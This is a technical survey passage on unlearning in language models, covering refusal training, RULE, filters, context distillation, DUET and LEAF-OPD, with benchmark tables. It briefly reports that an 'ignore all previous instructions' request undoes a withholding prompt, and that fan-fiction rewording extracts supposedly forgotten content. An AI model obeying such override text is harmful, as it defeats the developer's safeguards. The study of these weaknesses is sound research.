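The three altered models forgot about equally well. The first two had trained on correct answers about 20 similar people but were still useless on the next 20. Including near neighbours in the retain set is therefore not enough if the retain term barely changes when the model refuses. The utility score is a harmonic mean, so one sub-score of zero makes it zero. TriviaQA consists of short factual questions like those in the forget set. NPO, which doesn't train the model to refuse, scored zero on TriviaQA, so over-refusal is probably not the only cause of the losses on that benchmark.

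How far refusal spreads to harmless questions also depends on the forget set. In *CURaTE*, Bae, Lee and Yang (2026) applied supervised refusal training to TruthfulQA, whose misleading questions cover many subjects. The score on harmless questions with similar wording fell from 0.70 to 0.03, and the score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. On TOFU, the same method lowered the score on similar harmless questions only from 0.60 to 0.57. TOFU's forget questions are all about a few named authors, so the model can associate refusal with those authors. Because TruthfulQA's questions have no subject in common, the easiest rule to learn is to refuse questions in general.

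The most extreme result comes from Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*. They changed RMU so that it pushes forget text in a direction associated with refusal instead of a random one. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish the model's internal states on harmful and harmless instructions, and used the classifier's weights as the direction. They then made the model unlearn WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material and counted how often it refused harmless instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests.

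| Model and direction | Harmless requests refused (%) | MMLU | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 3.8 | 63.8 | 58.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, random | 4.8 | 62.7 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, refusal | 100.0 | 62.5 | 31.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 8.6 | 58.4 | 54.4 |
| Zephyr-7B, random | 9.6 | 54.9 | 26.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, refusal | 37.5 | 51.7 | 26.7 |

Llama-3-8B became useless as an assistant but lost only 1.3 points on MMLU, almost the same as with a random direction. The retain set was Wikipedia text, which contains no requests, and this may be why it didn't prevent the refusals. Ordinary refusal training doesn't deliberately add a refusal direction, so the 100 per cent refusal rate here doesn't show how often such training usually causes refusals.

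Most of Alpaca's requests are unrelated to dangerous subjects. XSTest and OR-Bench are harder tests because they contain harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as asking how to kill a computer process. They suit models that have unlearned hazardous knowledge, but neither would reveal that a model refuses questions about J. K. Rowling. A developer who makes a model unlearn a person or a book therefore also needs to test it with questions about similar people or books.

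### RULE and ReRULE

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RULE*, use reinforcement learning to teach the model where refusals should stop.

1. Fine-tune the model on refusals that name the target, such as "I'm not certain about Stephen King".
2. For each forget question, have another language model write a similar one about a different real person. These are the *boundary questions*.
3. Let the model write several answers to each question and give each answer a reward between 0 and 1.
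4. Make the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, with a KL penalty for moving away from the model produced by step 1.

An answer to a forget question earns 0.5 for containing a refusal phrase and 0.5 for naming the target. An answer to a boundary question earns 0.5 for not refusing and 0.5 for enough word overlap with the original model's answer.

GRPO, the main algorithm they tested, scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The score determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. If four answers earn 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, their scores are +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. If all four earn the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Step 1 matters because a model that never refuses produces no refusals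 to reward. The method is also coarse. *What Should LLMs Forget* points out that every token in an answer gets the same signal, whether or not it carries the target knowledge.

The next table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on RWKU. Forget and retain scores measure word overlap with the correct answers. The retain questions are about neighbouring subjects. A language model judged how natural the replies to forget questions were.

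| Method | Forget (lower is better) | Naturalness | Retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9 | 70.6 | 87.6 |
| NPO + KL retain term | 45.4 | 72.8 | 77.6 |
| RULE, step 1 only | 57.1 | 73.4 | 77.4 |
| RULE | 27.7 | 89.1 | 73.7 |
| RULE without step 1 | 71.4 | 65.7 | 85.2 |
| RULE without proper boundary questions | 19.9 | 25.4 | 23.6 |
| ReRULE | 24.2 | 82.1 | 74.1 |

RULE forgot much more than NPO and needed only about an eighth of the forget data, but it still lost 14 points on neighbouring questions. Its scores for reasoning and general factual knowledge did not fall. In one run, Zhang and colleagues replaced the proper boundary questions with questions about other RWKU targets, and the retain score collapsed. They attributed this to the model refusing everything, but fluent refusals should have kept the naturalness score high, so many of the replies were probably broken in some other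 way.

The naturalness score is also easy to misread. The judge gave full marks for truthfulness to a model that said "I'm not familiar with Stephen King", although the model had been answering questions about King before training. "I can't discuss Stephen King" would be more honest. In the same published example, the original model's correct answer got the lowest mark for helpfulness because it revealed the target, so that model's low naturalness score doesn't mean it wrote badly.

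ReRULE, from Pang, Zhang and colleagues, deals with questions that a model trained with RULE keeps getting wrong. Late in training, the answers to most questions all get similarly high rewards, so the model learns nothing more from them. ReRULE therefore stores groups of answers whose average reward is below 0.4 and trains on them again later. It weights each stored answer by how likely the current model is to write it, compared with the earlier version that wrote it.

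On the Harry Potter part of MUSE, this raised the retain score from 46.3 to 56.2, slightly above the original model's 55.2, without weakening forgetting. Storing random answers instead left the score at 46.3, so the choice of hard cases seems to matter. The benefit was small or absent on other benchmarks. The retain score on RWKU rose by 0.4 points, and Model Utility on TOFU fell from 0.615 to 0.608. Training took about 4 to 11 per cent longer. Both methods need a reward written for the task and many sampled answers. *LEAF-OPD* (Pang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) avoids these requirements by using a teacher's probabilities instead.

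### Leaving the weights alone

A developer can also make a model refuse without further training, by adding an instruction to every prompt. *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) found that this preserved the model's knowledge of other books but did a poor job of hiding the target books.

Filters work better. *CURaTE* trains a small separate model to turn each question into a list of numbers, with similar lists for questions that have the same meaning. When someone asks for content to be forgotten, the system stores the list for that request. It compares the list for each user's question with the stored lists. If the similarity of the closest match exceeds a threshold, the system returns a stock refusal. Otherwise, it passes the question to the unaltered language model.

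After three rounds of requests on TOFU, the filter had reduced word overlap on reworded forget questions from 0.51 to 0.04, while the retain score fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. On the TruthfulQA tests where refusal training scored 0.03 and 0.32, the filter scored 0.59 and 0.81. The 0.59 is still 0.11 below the original model's score, so the filter also refuses some harmless questions that resemble the target. Adding requests took 0.04 seconds per round, compared with about three to five minutes for most methods that retrain the weights.

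When the developer controls access to the model, a filter is the baseline that refusal training has to beat. But a filter removes nothing from the weights, and anyone who obtains them can run the model without it. Bae and colleagues also say they have not fully tested the filter against deliberate attempts to bypass it, or with thousands of requests.

### When one false alarm in a hundred is too many

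When few queries concern the target, even a low error rate can make most refusals wrong, whether they come from a filter or from training. Suppose 1,000 of a million queries concern the target, and the system refuses 95 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. It would correctly refuse 950 queries and wrongly refuse 9,990.

| | Queries | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| About the target | 1,000 | 950 |
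| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 |

Only 8.7 per cent of the 10,940 refusals are right. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent for half of the refusals to be right, and to about 0.01 per cent for nine in ten to be right.

This problem is less visible on benchmarks because targets make up a much larger share of their questions than of real traffic. On its benchmarks, *CURaTE*'s filter catches 93 per cent of the targets, and 90 per cent of its refusals are correct. If half of those test questions were targets, its false-alarm rate would be about 10 per cent. The rate would probably be lower in real traffic, which contains fewer questions close to the target.

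Most wrong refusals may come from a small share of queries. Suppose 20,000 of the harmless queries are close to the target and the system refuses 30 per cent of them, but only 0.1 per cent of the other 979,000. The first group produces 6,000 wrong refusals and the second 979. Lowering the rate for close queries to 3 per cent would cut the total from 6,979 to 1,579.

### Which harmless questions to train on

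Training a filter on harmless questions that resemble the target reduces false alarms. When Bae and colleagues used random questions as the harmless examples, 58 per cent of their filter's refusals were right. When they used questions that looked like the target but meant something else, 90 per cent were right, which works out to about a seventh as many false alarms. But the share of targets the filter missed rose from 0.2 to 6.9 per cent. In the million-query example, a sevenfold cut in false alarms would still leave about 1,400 wrong refusals.

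For refusal training, a reasonable starting point is to pair each forget question with one similar question that the model should still answer. RULE uses that ratio, and Yuan and colleagues used equal numbers of people to forget and to retain. But RULE's similar questions all name somebody else, so a model that refuses anything mentioning Stephen King can earn the full reward. That is fine if the model should forget everything about King, but if the target is only his medical history, the training set also needs questions about his novels. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, report that refusals meant for one private relationship spread to other questions about the same person or company, and that distinctive refusals can reveal what a developer removed.

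The mixture also needs ordinary requests from outside the subject. Yuan and colleagues had a model forget TOFU's authors in nine rounds of 10 per cent each, using the remaining authors as the retain set. As that set shrank, the model's general knowledge collapsed, even with answer preservation. Adding Alpaca examples to keep the set at 2,000 examples largely prevented the collapse.

Whatever the mixture, the retain term should penalise refusals directly, as answer preservation and RULE's reward do, or give extra weight to the first token, as JensUn++ does. Tests for over-refusal need many prompts. If a model refuses none of 100 harmless prompts, its true refusal rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, and if it refuses none of 3,000, the rate could still be as high as 0.1 per cent.

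## Distilling a model that was told to withhold

A developer can instruct a model to withhold a subject, but a user can often cancel that instruction with another one. Zhong and colleagues told Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to answer as if it had never known the Harry Potter books. On 500 questions about the books, word overlap with the correct answers fell from 39.99 to 4.52. When they added a request to ignore all previous instructions, the overlap rose to 37.62. They then trained the same behaviour into the weights, which left no instruction to cancel. The trained model scored 5.98 without the request and 7.27 with it.

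The training is a form of distillation in which the student learns to match the outputs of a *prompted teacher*. The teacher is a copy of the model that receives the instruction followed by a question, while the student receives only the question. Because the teacher's outputs are the training target, nobody has to supply the answers to be forgotten or write refusals. After training, the developer discards the teacher and the instruction.

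### Context distillation

The technique is older than its use in unlearning. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Amanda Askell and colleagues, introduced it under the name *context distillation*, as a way to get the effect of a long prompt without including the prompt every time. The prompt consisted of 14 conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. The loss, computed on ordinary text, was

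**KL(original model with the prompt ‖ new model without it)**

Training on the words of the prompt would have had a different effect. A model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next, but training a model on that list doesn't make it predict 64 at the start of a new text. Similarly, training a model on the sentence "You never knew about Harry Potter" would mostly make it more likely to write that sentence.

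People who compared the two models preferred the prompted one about 53 per cent of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation lost a little of the prompt's benefit. In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) extended the method to task instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, and found that later instructions could overwrite earlier ones. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) uses the method to add facts from documents. In unlearning, the teacher is instructed to leave facts out.

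### Teachers built by changing logits

*UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) creates a teacher without a prompt. At each position in the text to be forgotten, it subtracts a fixed amount γ from the original model's logit for the token that comes next. The student then trains on the resulting probabilities.

The table compares this teacher with a prompted one, using invented logits for the question "What is the name of Harry Potter's owl?" The example has a vocabulary of four tokens, with "Hedwig" as a single token, and γ is 10. Each cell shows the logit, then the probability.

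| First token | Original model | UNDIAL's teacher | Prompted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hedwig" | 19 → 0.970 | 9 → 0.001 | 12 → 0.002 |
| "The" | 15.4 → 0.027 | 15.4 → 0.888 | 15 → 0.042 |
| "I" (as in "I don't know") | 13 → 0.002 | 13 → 0.081 | 18 → 0.842 |
| "Unfortunately" | 12 → 0.001 | 12 → 0.030 | 16 → 0.114 |

UNDIAL's teacher only makes "Hedwig" less likely, and the other three tokens keep the same odds relative to one another. The student therefore learns to produce the original model's next most likely answer, which may be a wrong name. The prompted teacher also makes the tokens that begin a refusal more likely.

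Unlike gradient ascent, UNDIAL trains the model towards a fixed distribution, so training has a definite end point. Dong and colleagues tested it on a GPT-Neo model with only 125 million weights. With γ at 10, the overlap between the model's output and text it had memorised fell from 0.202 to 0.019. Tripling γ to 30 changed little, since the memorised token was already very unlikely. Average accuracy on six question-answering tests stayed almost the same (0.503 before, 0.499 after), but MAUVE, a score for how closely generated text resembles human text, fell from 0.718 to 0.450. With γ at 3, MAUVE was 0.674, but about half of the measured memorisation remained.

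Wang, Zi and colleagues (2024), in *RKLD*, find the tokens to suppress by training a second copy of the model further on the forget set. Any token whose logit rises during that training probably belongs to the forgotten content, so the teacher lowers it:

**teacher's logit = original logit − α × (increase in the logit, or zero if it fell)**

With α set to 8, a rise of 0.5 lowers the teacher's logit by 4. On its own, this teacher is a poor unlearned model because it generalises badly to reworded questions and the subtraction damages its other answers. The student trained on it does better, so a developer can't always judge such a teacher by its own scores.

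RKLD uses reverse KL divergence, which weights the difference between student and teacher by the student's probabilities. Suppose the student gives "Karachi", the answer to be forgotten, a probability of 0.9, and all other answers share the remaining 0.1. If the teacher gives "Karachi" 0.01, the forward divergence is 2.22 and the reverse is 3.82. If the teacher gives it 0.0001, the forward divergence barely rises, to 2.30, but the reverse rises to 7.96. Reverse KL therefore penalises the student more for keeping a token to which the teacher gives almost no probability. On the task of forgetting 10 per cent of TOFU's authors, Forget Quality peaked at 0.52 with reverse KL and at about 0.00000001 with forward KL.

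RKLD also did relatively little damage to the model's other knowledge. When forgetting 5 per cent of the authors without retain data, it had a Model Utility of 0.56, compared with 0.34 for NPO. The published version, *Balancing Forget Quality and Model Utility* (2025), adds a test on passages from Harry Potter. There, RKLD lowered average accuracy on general tests from 57.66 to 57.01, while gradient ascent lowered it to 41.57.

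A third kind of teacher is a system of several models. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, train two small models, one with the forget set and one without it, and use the difference between them to correct a large model:

**teacher's logits = large model's logits + α × (logits without the forget set − logits with it)**

If the small model that saw the forget set gives "Karachi" a logit of 9 and the other small model gives it 3, the correction is −9 when α is 1.5. Merchant and Levy can use the three models together to answer users, or distil their combined output into the large model. They tried both on an 8-billion-weight model that had to forget 10 per cent of TOFU's authors. Utility is relative to the original model, and higher scores are better in every column.

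| Method | Utility | Forgetting | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models together | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Distilled student | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| UNDIAL | 1.07 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| NPO | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

The student was slightly worse than its teacher on all three measures, though the 99 per cent intervals for utility overlap. UNDIAL kept the most utility, but its low privacy score means it was still easy to tell apart from a retrained model.

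Running all three models takes about 25 per cent more computation per token here, since the two small models have a billion weights each. By Merchant and Levy's formula, ten passes of distillation save computation overall once the model has processed about 130 times as many tokens as the forget set contains, which a public service would soon do.

These three teachers suit a developer who wants the model to behave like one retrained without the target data, which would guess when asked about it. A prompted teacher is a better fit when the developer wants the model to refuse openly, or can describe the target but has no text about it.

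### How DUET works

DUET, Zhong and colleagues' method, distils a prompted teacher. For Harry Potter, it works as follows.

1. Collect 100 questions about the books, without answers, and 100 general-knowledge questions as the retain set. Together they come to 2,233 tokens, compared with about 1.44 million in the books.
2. Write the teacher's instruction. Zhong and colleagues had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, refine theirs repeatedly while they checked forgetting and utility.
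3. Give the teacher the instruction and a question, give the student the question alone, and record both sets of logits for the first token of the answer.
4. Select the 1,000 tokens with the highest teacher logits.
5. Compare the student's logit with the teacher's for each of those tokens, add up the losses, and update the student.
6. Go through all the questions three times, with forget and retain questions mixed in each batch.

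DUET has no separate retain term and no λ to tune. The retain questions go through the same steps, with the instruction in the teacher's prompt. If the instruction doesn't change the teacher's answers to questions unrelated to Harry Potter, the student learns to answer them as usual.

The loss for each token is the *Huber loss*. If d is the student's logit minus the teacher's, the loss with the usual threshold of 1 is

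**d²/2 if d is between −1 and 1, and |d| − ½ otherwise**

The next table applies it to the owl question. Training again moves each of the student's logits against the slope.

| First token | Student's logit | Teacher's logit | d | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hedwig" | 19 | 12 | +7 | 6.5 | +1 |
| "The" | 15.4 | 15 | +0.4 | 0.08 | +0.4 |
| "I" | 13 | 18 | −5 | 4.5 | −1 |
| "Unfortunately" | 12 | 16 | −4 | 3.5 | −1 |

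The total is 14.58. Training lowers "Hedwig" and raises the two refusal tokens equally strongly, because the slope never exceeds 1 in size. With squared error (d²/2), the slope for "Hedwig" would be 7, so a few large differences could dominate the update.

Matching logits is stricter than matching probabilities. If the student's logits were all 2 higher than the teacher's, the two models would give identical probabilities, but each token would still add 1.5 to the loss. Zhong and colleagues prefer logits because probabilities show only how tokens compare with one another.

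A loss that leaves out low-ranked tokens may miss the answer the student is meant to forget. If the example used only the teacher's top three tokens, the loss would ignore "Hedwig". The student could then match the teacher's scores for those three tokens exactly, at 18, 16 and 15, and still answer "Hedwig" with a score of 19. Using the top 1,000 tokens makes the loss more likely to include the answer to be forgotten.

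### Where the retain score falls

The prompted model's own scores make it possible to see how much was lost before any training took place.

| Model | Forget overlap, 500 questions | Retain overlap, 100 questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.99 | 84.29 | 61.46 |
| Original with the instruction | 4.52 | 80.09 | 61.46 |
| DUET student | 5.98 | 78.33 | 61.45 |

The retain score fell by 4.20 points with the instruction and another 1.76 with distillation, for a total loss of 5.96. A developer who wants to reduce the loss should therefore first try improving the instruction, which takes no training.

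The split between distillation and the instruction is uncertain. The retain test has only 100 questions, and Zhong and colleagues give a retain score of 76.33, not 78.33, for the same settings in two other comparisons. With that score, distillation would account for 3.76 points, almost as many as the instruction. Word overlap is also a rough measure, so some of the 4.20 points may not be over-refusal.

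The MMLU column is harder to interpret because the first two scores are identical to two decimal places. This could mean that the instruction changed no answers, or that the test was run without it.

The teacher reads the instruction before retain questions too, so whenever it refuses a harmless one, the student learns to over-refuse. Zhong and colleagues tested whether this mattered by removing the instruction from the retain questions only. If the student had simply copied the prompted teacher's losses, this should have recovered some of them. Instead, the retain score was 77.82, about the same as before, and MMLU fell from 61.52 to 59.16. The student may have lost those points because refusals spread from the forget questions. But none of the retain questions were about Harry Potter, so the instruction was easy to ignore. Questions about other fantasy novels would be a harder test.

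### Changing the data, the instruction and the teacher

Zhong and colleagues changed one part of DUET at a time.

| Change | Forget overlap, 500 questions | Retain overlap | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.98 | 78.33 | 61.45 |
| No retain questions | 4.52 | 69.31 | 55.17 |
| Short instruction | 10.14 | 81.98 | 60.71 |
| Instruction to refuse everything | 25.59 | 50.54 | 60.87 |
| Irrelevant instruction | 27.58 | 83.50 | 61.45 |
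| Top 1 logit | 5.66 | 63.23 | 58.83 |
| Top 5,000 logits | 9.62 | 74.59 | 59.38 |
| Three prompted teachers | 9.77 | 81.02 | 60.13 |
| Prompted, gradient ascent and NPO teachers | 10.28 | 58.58 | 45.43 |
| Every token of the answer | 6.12 | 77.28 | 55.86 |

Without retain questions, the student lost another 9 points of word overlap and 6 on MMLU, so a retain set is still necessary even with a good teacher. More questions of the same kind didn't help. With 500 forget and 500 retain questions instead of 100 of each, the retain score was 76.49 and MMLU was 59.35.

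Replacing the distilled retain questions with an ordinary KL retain term gave contradictory results. In one comparison, the student forgot well but had a retain score of only 69.54. In another, its retain score was 81.09, but it still scored 30.33 on the forget questions. The weight on the KL term, which DUET's single loss avoids having to tune, may have differed between the two comparisons.

When the teacher was told "Do not answer any question", the student's score fell by 34 points on the retain questions but by less than 1 on MMLU. There was also little forgetting. The irrelevant instruction, "Shorten your answer", is a useful control because it did not mention Harry Potter. Forget overlap still fell by 12 points, presumably in part because shorter answers share fewer words with the reference answers. A drop of that size is therefore poor evidence of forgetting. UNDIAL scored 29.09 in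 the same test.

The short instruction, "Don't answer any question related to Harry Potter", preserved more overlap on the retain set than the refined one but left more of the content meant to be forgotten.

Training on the teacher's single highest logit produced as much forgetting as training on 1,000, so the gap in the "Hedwig" example caused no visible trouble. But the retain score was 15 points lower, perhaps because nothing constrained the other logits. With 5,000 logits, both forgetting and retention were worse, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to noise from tokens the model would never choose.

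Averaging a prompted teacher with models altered by gradient ascent and NPO lowered MMLU by 16 points, because a student copies its teacher's damage along with its forgetting. Three prompted teachers, given a plain, a polite and a strict instruction, did much better. Zhong and colleagues rank this version below a single teacher because it forgot less, but it also had a higher retain score. The two might do about equally well at equal forgetting.

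Training on every token of the answer gave about the same forgetting and retain score as training on the first token, but lowered the MMLU score by 5.6 points. Zhong and colleagues argue that the first token largely determines whether the model answers or refuses. Training on only the first token saves computation, but it never covers what the student does once part of the answer is already there.

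The learning rate matters as much as most of these choices. At 0.000001, the student scored 24.76 on the forget questions and 82.82 on the retain questions. At 0.000003, the usual setting, the scores were 6.12 and 76.33, and at 0.000007 they were 2.76 and 52.83. The last increase lowered the forget score by about 3 points and the retain score by more than 23.

### Compared with plain refusal training

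Refusal training on the same questions barely worked. With retain data, it lowered forget overlap only from 39.99 to 37.75, but it also lowered the retain score, which measures performance on harmless questions, from 84.29 to 75.32. DUET lowered forget overlap by 34 points and the retain score by 6.

DUET's focus on the first token doesn't explain the difference. When Zhong and colleagues trained on retain data and on only the first token of each written refusal, forget overlap was 39.03 and the retain score was 60.47. They credit the teacher's logits, which specify how likely many possible first tokens should be instead of marking one as right. On retain questions, those logits also train the student to keep answering.

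That explanation is plausible, but the comparison may exaggerate the benefit. Yuan and colleagues used refusal training to make a model forget real people thoroughly, so the settings probably explain part of its failure here. Zhong and colleagues list learning rates for DUET and most of its rivals but not for refusal training. DUET also forgot well with a single logit, so using the full set of logits seems to matter more for protecting other answers than for forgetting.

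### Other formats, models and subjects

The loss was larger when the model continued a passage than when it answered a question. On 100 general passages, word overlap fell from 65.75 to 55.26 after DUET's usual training, although the model still suppressed most Harry Potter content. A student model that has learned to begin its answers with "Unfortunately" may also start that way when continuing a passage.

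Zhong and colleagues fixed this by matching the training to the task. They rewrote the questions as statements and told the teacher to continue them naturally without referring to Harry Potter. The retain score rose to 67.19, slightly above the original model's, and overlap on Harry Potter passages fell from 7.14 to 1.58. A developer whose users both ask questions and have the model continue text should probably train on both formats, though Zhong and colleagues didn't test a mixture.

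DUET did less well on other models. Each cell gives the score before and after unlearning Harry Potter.

| Model | Forget overlap, 500 questions | Retain overlap | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 31.89 → 16.72 | 73.39 → 70.01 | 65.48 → 65.29 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 50.40 → 24.58 | 89.71 → 73.88 | 59.74 → 58.90 |

Mistral lost almost 16 points on the retain questions and kept about half of its forget score. The 3-billion-weight Llama model, on which Zhong and colleagues ran their ablations, is therefore the most favourable of the three cases. None of their models has more than about 7 billion weights, so the results are a poor guide to how much performance a much larger model would lose. A larger model might follow the instruction more precisely and so be a better teacher for the student, but this needs testing.

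On WMDP, DUET lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 63.70 to 29.40 in biology and from 43.68 to 26.60 in cybersecurity. Its MMLU score rose by about 2.5 points in both cases. The score rose almost as much after refusal training, so the retain questions that both methods share are a more likely cause than anything specific to DUET.

The cybersecurity result came from instructing the teacher to refuse all questions about computer security, including technical ones about vulnerabilities and network security. A student that copied the teacher faithfully would be unable to help someone secure a home network. The biology instruction was narrower and named biological weapons, dangerous pathogens and information that could harm public health.

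Distillation also didn't stop people from getting at the content by rewording their questions. When Zhong and colleagues presented Harry Potter questions as requests for fan fiction or academic research, a judge model found the target information in 36 per cent of DUET's answers, compared with 40 per cent for gradient ascent.

### Testing the instruction before training

A developer can run all of these checks on the original model, with and without the instruction.

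1. **Compare several instructions.** Include a short one and a few different styles. *Visual-Noise Guided In-Context Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) also tries plain, polite and strict versions, for a model that handles images. Each should name the target and say that other questions deserve normal answers.
2. **Measure withholding.** Use several hundred forget questions, including reworded ones and ones that describe the target without naming it. If the teacher reveals an answer, the student will learn to reveal it too.
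3. **Add a control.** Run the same questions with an irrelevant instruction, such as one asking for shorter answers. Only the fall beyond the control's is evidence of withholding.
4. **Measure the cost on harmless questions.** Compare free-form answers with and without the instruction, and count refusals separately. At least half of the questions should be close to the target, such as questions about other fantasy novels or ordinary network security. Run MMLU with the instruction in place, but don't rely on it.
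5. **Inspect the first token.** For a sample of forget questions, list the teacher's ten highest logits. The forgotten answer shouldn't be among them. For harmless questions, the most likely token should usually be the same with and without the instruction.
6. **Start the answer for the teacher.** Give it "The owl's name is Hed" and see whether it finishes the name. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* warns that a teacher told it doesn't know an answer still tends to complete one that has already begun. That paper removes the target tokens from the teacher's output before distilling it.
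7. **Try every format that users will use.** An instruction written for questions may produce refusals in the middle of a story.
8. **Choose on one set of questions and report on another.** An instruction refined against a small test will look better on that test than it is.

If the teacher refuses too many harmless questions, the developer should narrow the instruction and repeat the checks before training. If no wording gets the teacher to withhold the target knowledge while still answering questions on closely related topics, the model may not distinguish the two well enough to serve as a teacher.

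## Distilling on the student's own answers

A prompted teacher can refuse every forget question and still train the student poorly. Pang and colleagues, who developed LEAF-OPD, give an example from TOFU about the birthplace of an invented author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Under an instruction to protect private details, the teacher replies, "I'm sorry, I cannot answer that question." But if the reply already begins "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in", the teacher gives "Kuwait" nearly the same probability as it would without the instruction. This happens because a language model predicts each token from all the text before it, and the first half of a factual sentence makes the rest very likely.

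A student trained on this teacher learns how to begin a refusal but learns little about what to do once it has begun the true answer. DUET avoids this problem by training only on the first token. The methods below train on whole answers, so they need a teacher that keeps correcting the student after it has begun the true answer.

### Scoring text the student has just written

Most distillation trains the student on a fixed set of texts. In use, though, a model continues its own words, and once these depart from the training texts it is working from half-finished answers it never trained on. *On-policy distillation* avoids the mismatch by training on whatever the student currently writes. ("Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for a model's way of choosing its next token.)

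Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, used a single model as both teacher and student to improve its mathematics:

1. The student reads a problem and writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the problem, a correct solution and the student's answer. It writes nothing, but one pass over the text gives its probabilities for the next token at every position.
3. The loss is the divergence between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over all positions.
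4. Training updates the student only, and the student then writes new answers.

The student gets a separate correction for every token, which it does not get under GRPO, the algorithm behind RULE. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, more than half of GRPO's batches soon carried no signal. For unlearning, an instruction to withhold the target replaces the correct solution in step 2.

### How the correction fades

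Teachers become less reliable when continuing a student's text in other tasks too. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this on mathematics problems in *Less is More*. The teacher solved 65.30 per cent of the problems on its own, 62.70 per cent when it had to continue from the first 100 tokens of a weaker student's attempt, and 51.75 per cent when it had to continue from the first 300 tokens, barely more than the student's own 50.95 per cent.

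With refusals, the correction is concentrated even earlier in the answer. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared a model with and without a safety instruction, token by token, on the answers it gave to 500 harmful requests without the instruction. The difference peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, add that the teacher's predictions become less confident as the student's text grows. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a teacher can become unreliable after a student's error.

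Zhou and colleagues solve the problem by training on only the first 100 tokens. In the pairing above, the student then scored 65.85, compared with 62.35 after training on full answers, and it also moved closer to the teacher on later tokens that it hadn't trained on. This suits mathematics, where the opening often sets the plan. In a TOFU answer, the secret usually comes at the end of the sentence, so the opening reveals little, and 100 tokens would cover the whole answer anyway. LEAF-OPD strengthens the teacher instead.

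### The Supervision Signal

The last section suggested starting a forbidden answer for the teacher and seeing whether it finishes it. Pang and colleagues turn that check into a number. They take answers in which the original model states the target facts, and for each token compute

**Δ = ln P(token, with the instruction) − ln P(token, without it)**

A negative Δ means that the instruction makes the true answer's token less likely. The *Supervision Signal*, SS, from position s to position e is the average with its sign reversed:

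**SS = −(Δₛ + … + Δₑ) / (e − s + 1)**

SS₁ covers the whole answer, and SS₀.₅ covers its second half. An SS of 1 means that the instruction makes the covered tokens about 2.7 times less likely on geometric average. Pang and colleagues call a teacher good if both values, averaged over the forget set, exceed 1.

In this example with invented figures, the true answer is "Born in Kuwait City". The numbers in brackets are −Δ.

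| Token | Without the instruction | Weak teacher | Strong teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Born" | 0.80 | 0.0004 (7.6) | 0.0004 (7.6) |
| "in" | 0.90 | 0.81 (0.1) | 0.09 (2.3) |
| "Kuwait" | 0.90 | 0.81 (0.1) | 0.045 (3.0) |
| "City" | 0.95 | 0.95 (0.0) | 0.095 (2.3) |
| **SS₁** | | **1.95** | **3.80** |
| **SS₀.₅** | | **0.05** | **2.65** |

The weak teacher passes on SS₁ because its first token accounts for the whole average, so the second half needs a separate score. In a 20-token answer, the same first token would bring SS₁ to only about 0.4.

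The threshold of 1 is a rule of thumb, since Pang and colleagues did not compare it with others. The score also measures only whether the true tokens become less likely. A teacher that produced nonsense would do well on it, so someone still has to read the teacher's replies.

Fu and colleagues judge a teacher differently, by its *flip rate*, the share of harmful requests for which the instruction turns an unsafe answer into a safe one. They tried three instructions, with flip rates from 9 to 78 per cent, on three models. In every model, the higher the flip rate, the less harmful the student became. But the flip rate measures only answers that the teacher writes from the beginning. In the Basil example, the weak and strong teachers give the same refusal word for word, so the flip rate could not distinguish them. A developer who trains on whole answers needs both kinds of check.

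### How LEAF-OPD trains

1. **Strengthen a weak teacher.** Fine-tune the model briefly so that it refuses more firmly when the instruction is present. For TOFU this took 20 made-up questions about made-up people, for RWKU 240, and for MUSE-News 100 of the benchmark's 2,666 source records. In half of the forget examples for MUSE-News, up to 20 tokens of the true text come before the refusal, so the model learns to break off partway.
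2. **Make two copies of the result.** One is the teacher, which stays frozen, and the other is the student.
3. **Train on forget questions.** The student writes one answer without seeing the instruction. The teacher reads the instruction, the question and that answer, and the student's probabilities move towards the teacher's at every token.
4. **Train on retain questions in the same way, but give the teacher no instruction.** The two copies begin identical, so this loss starts at zero and grows only if the student drifts.

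TOFU's smallest task has 40 forget questions and 3,960 retain questions, so Pang and colleagues use each forget question 45 times.

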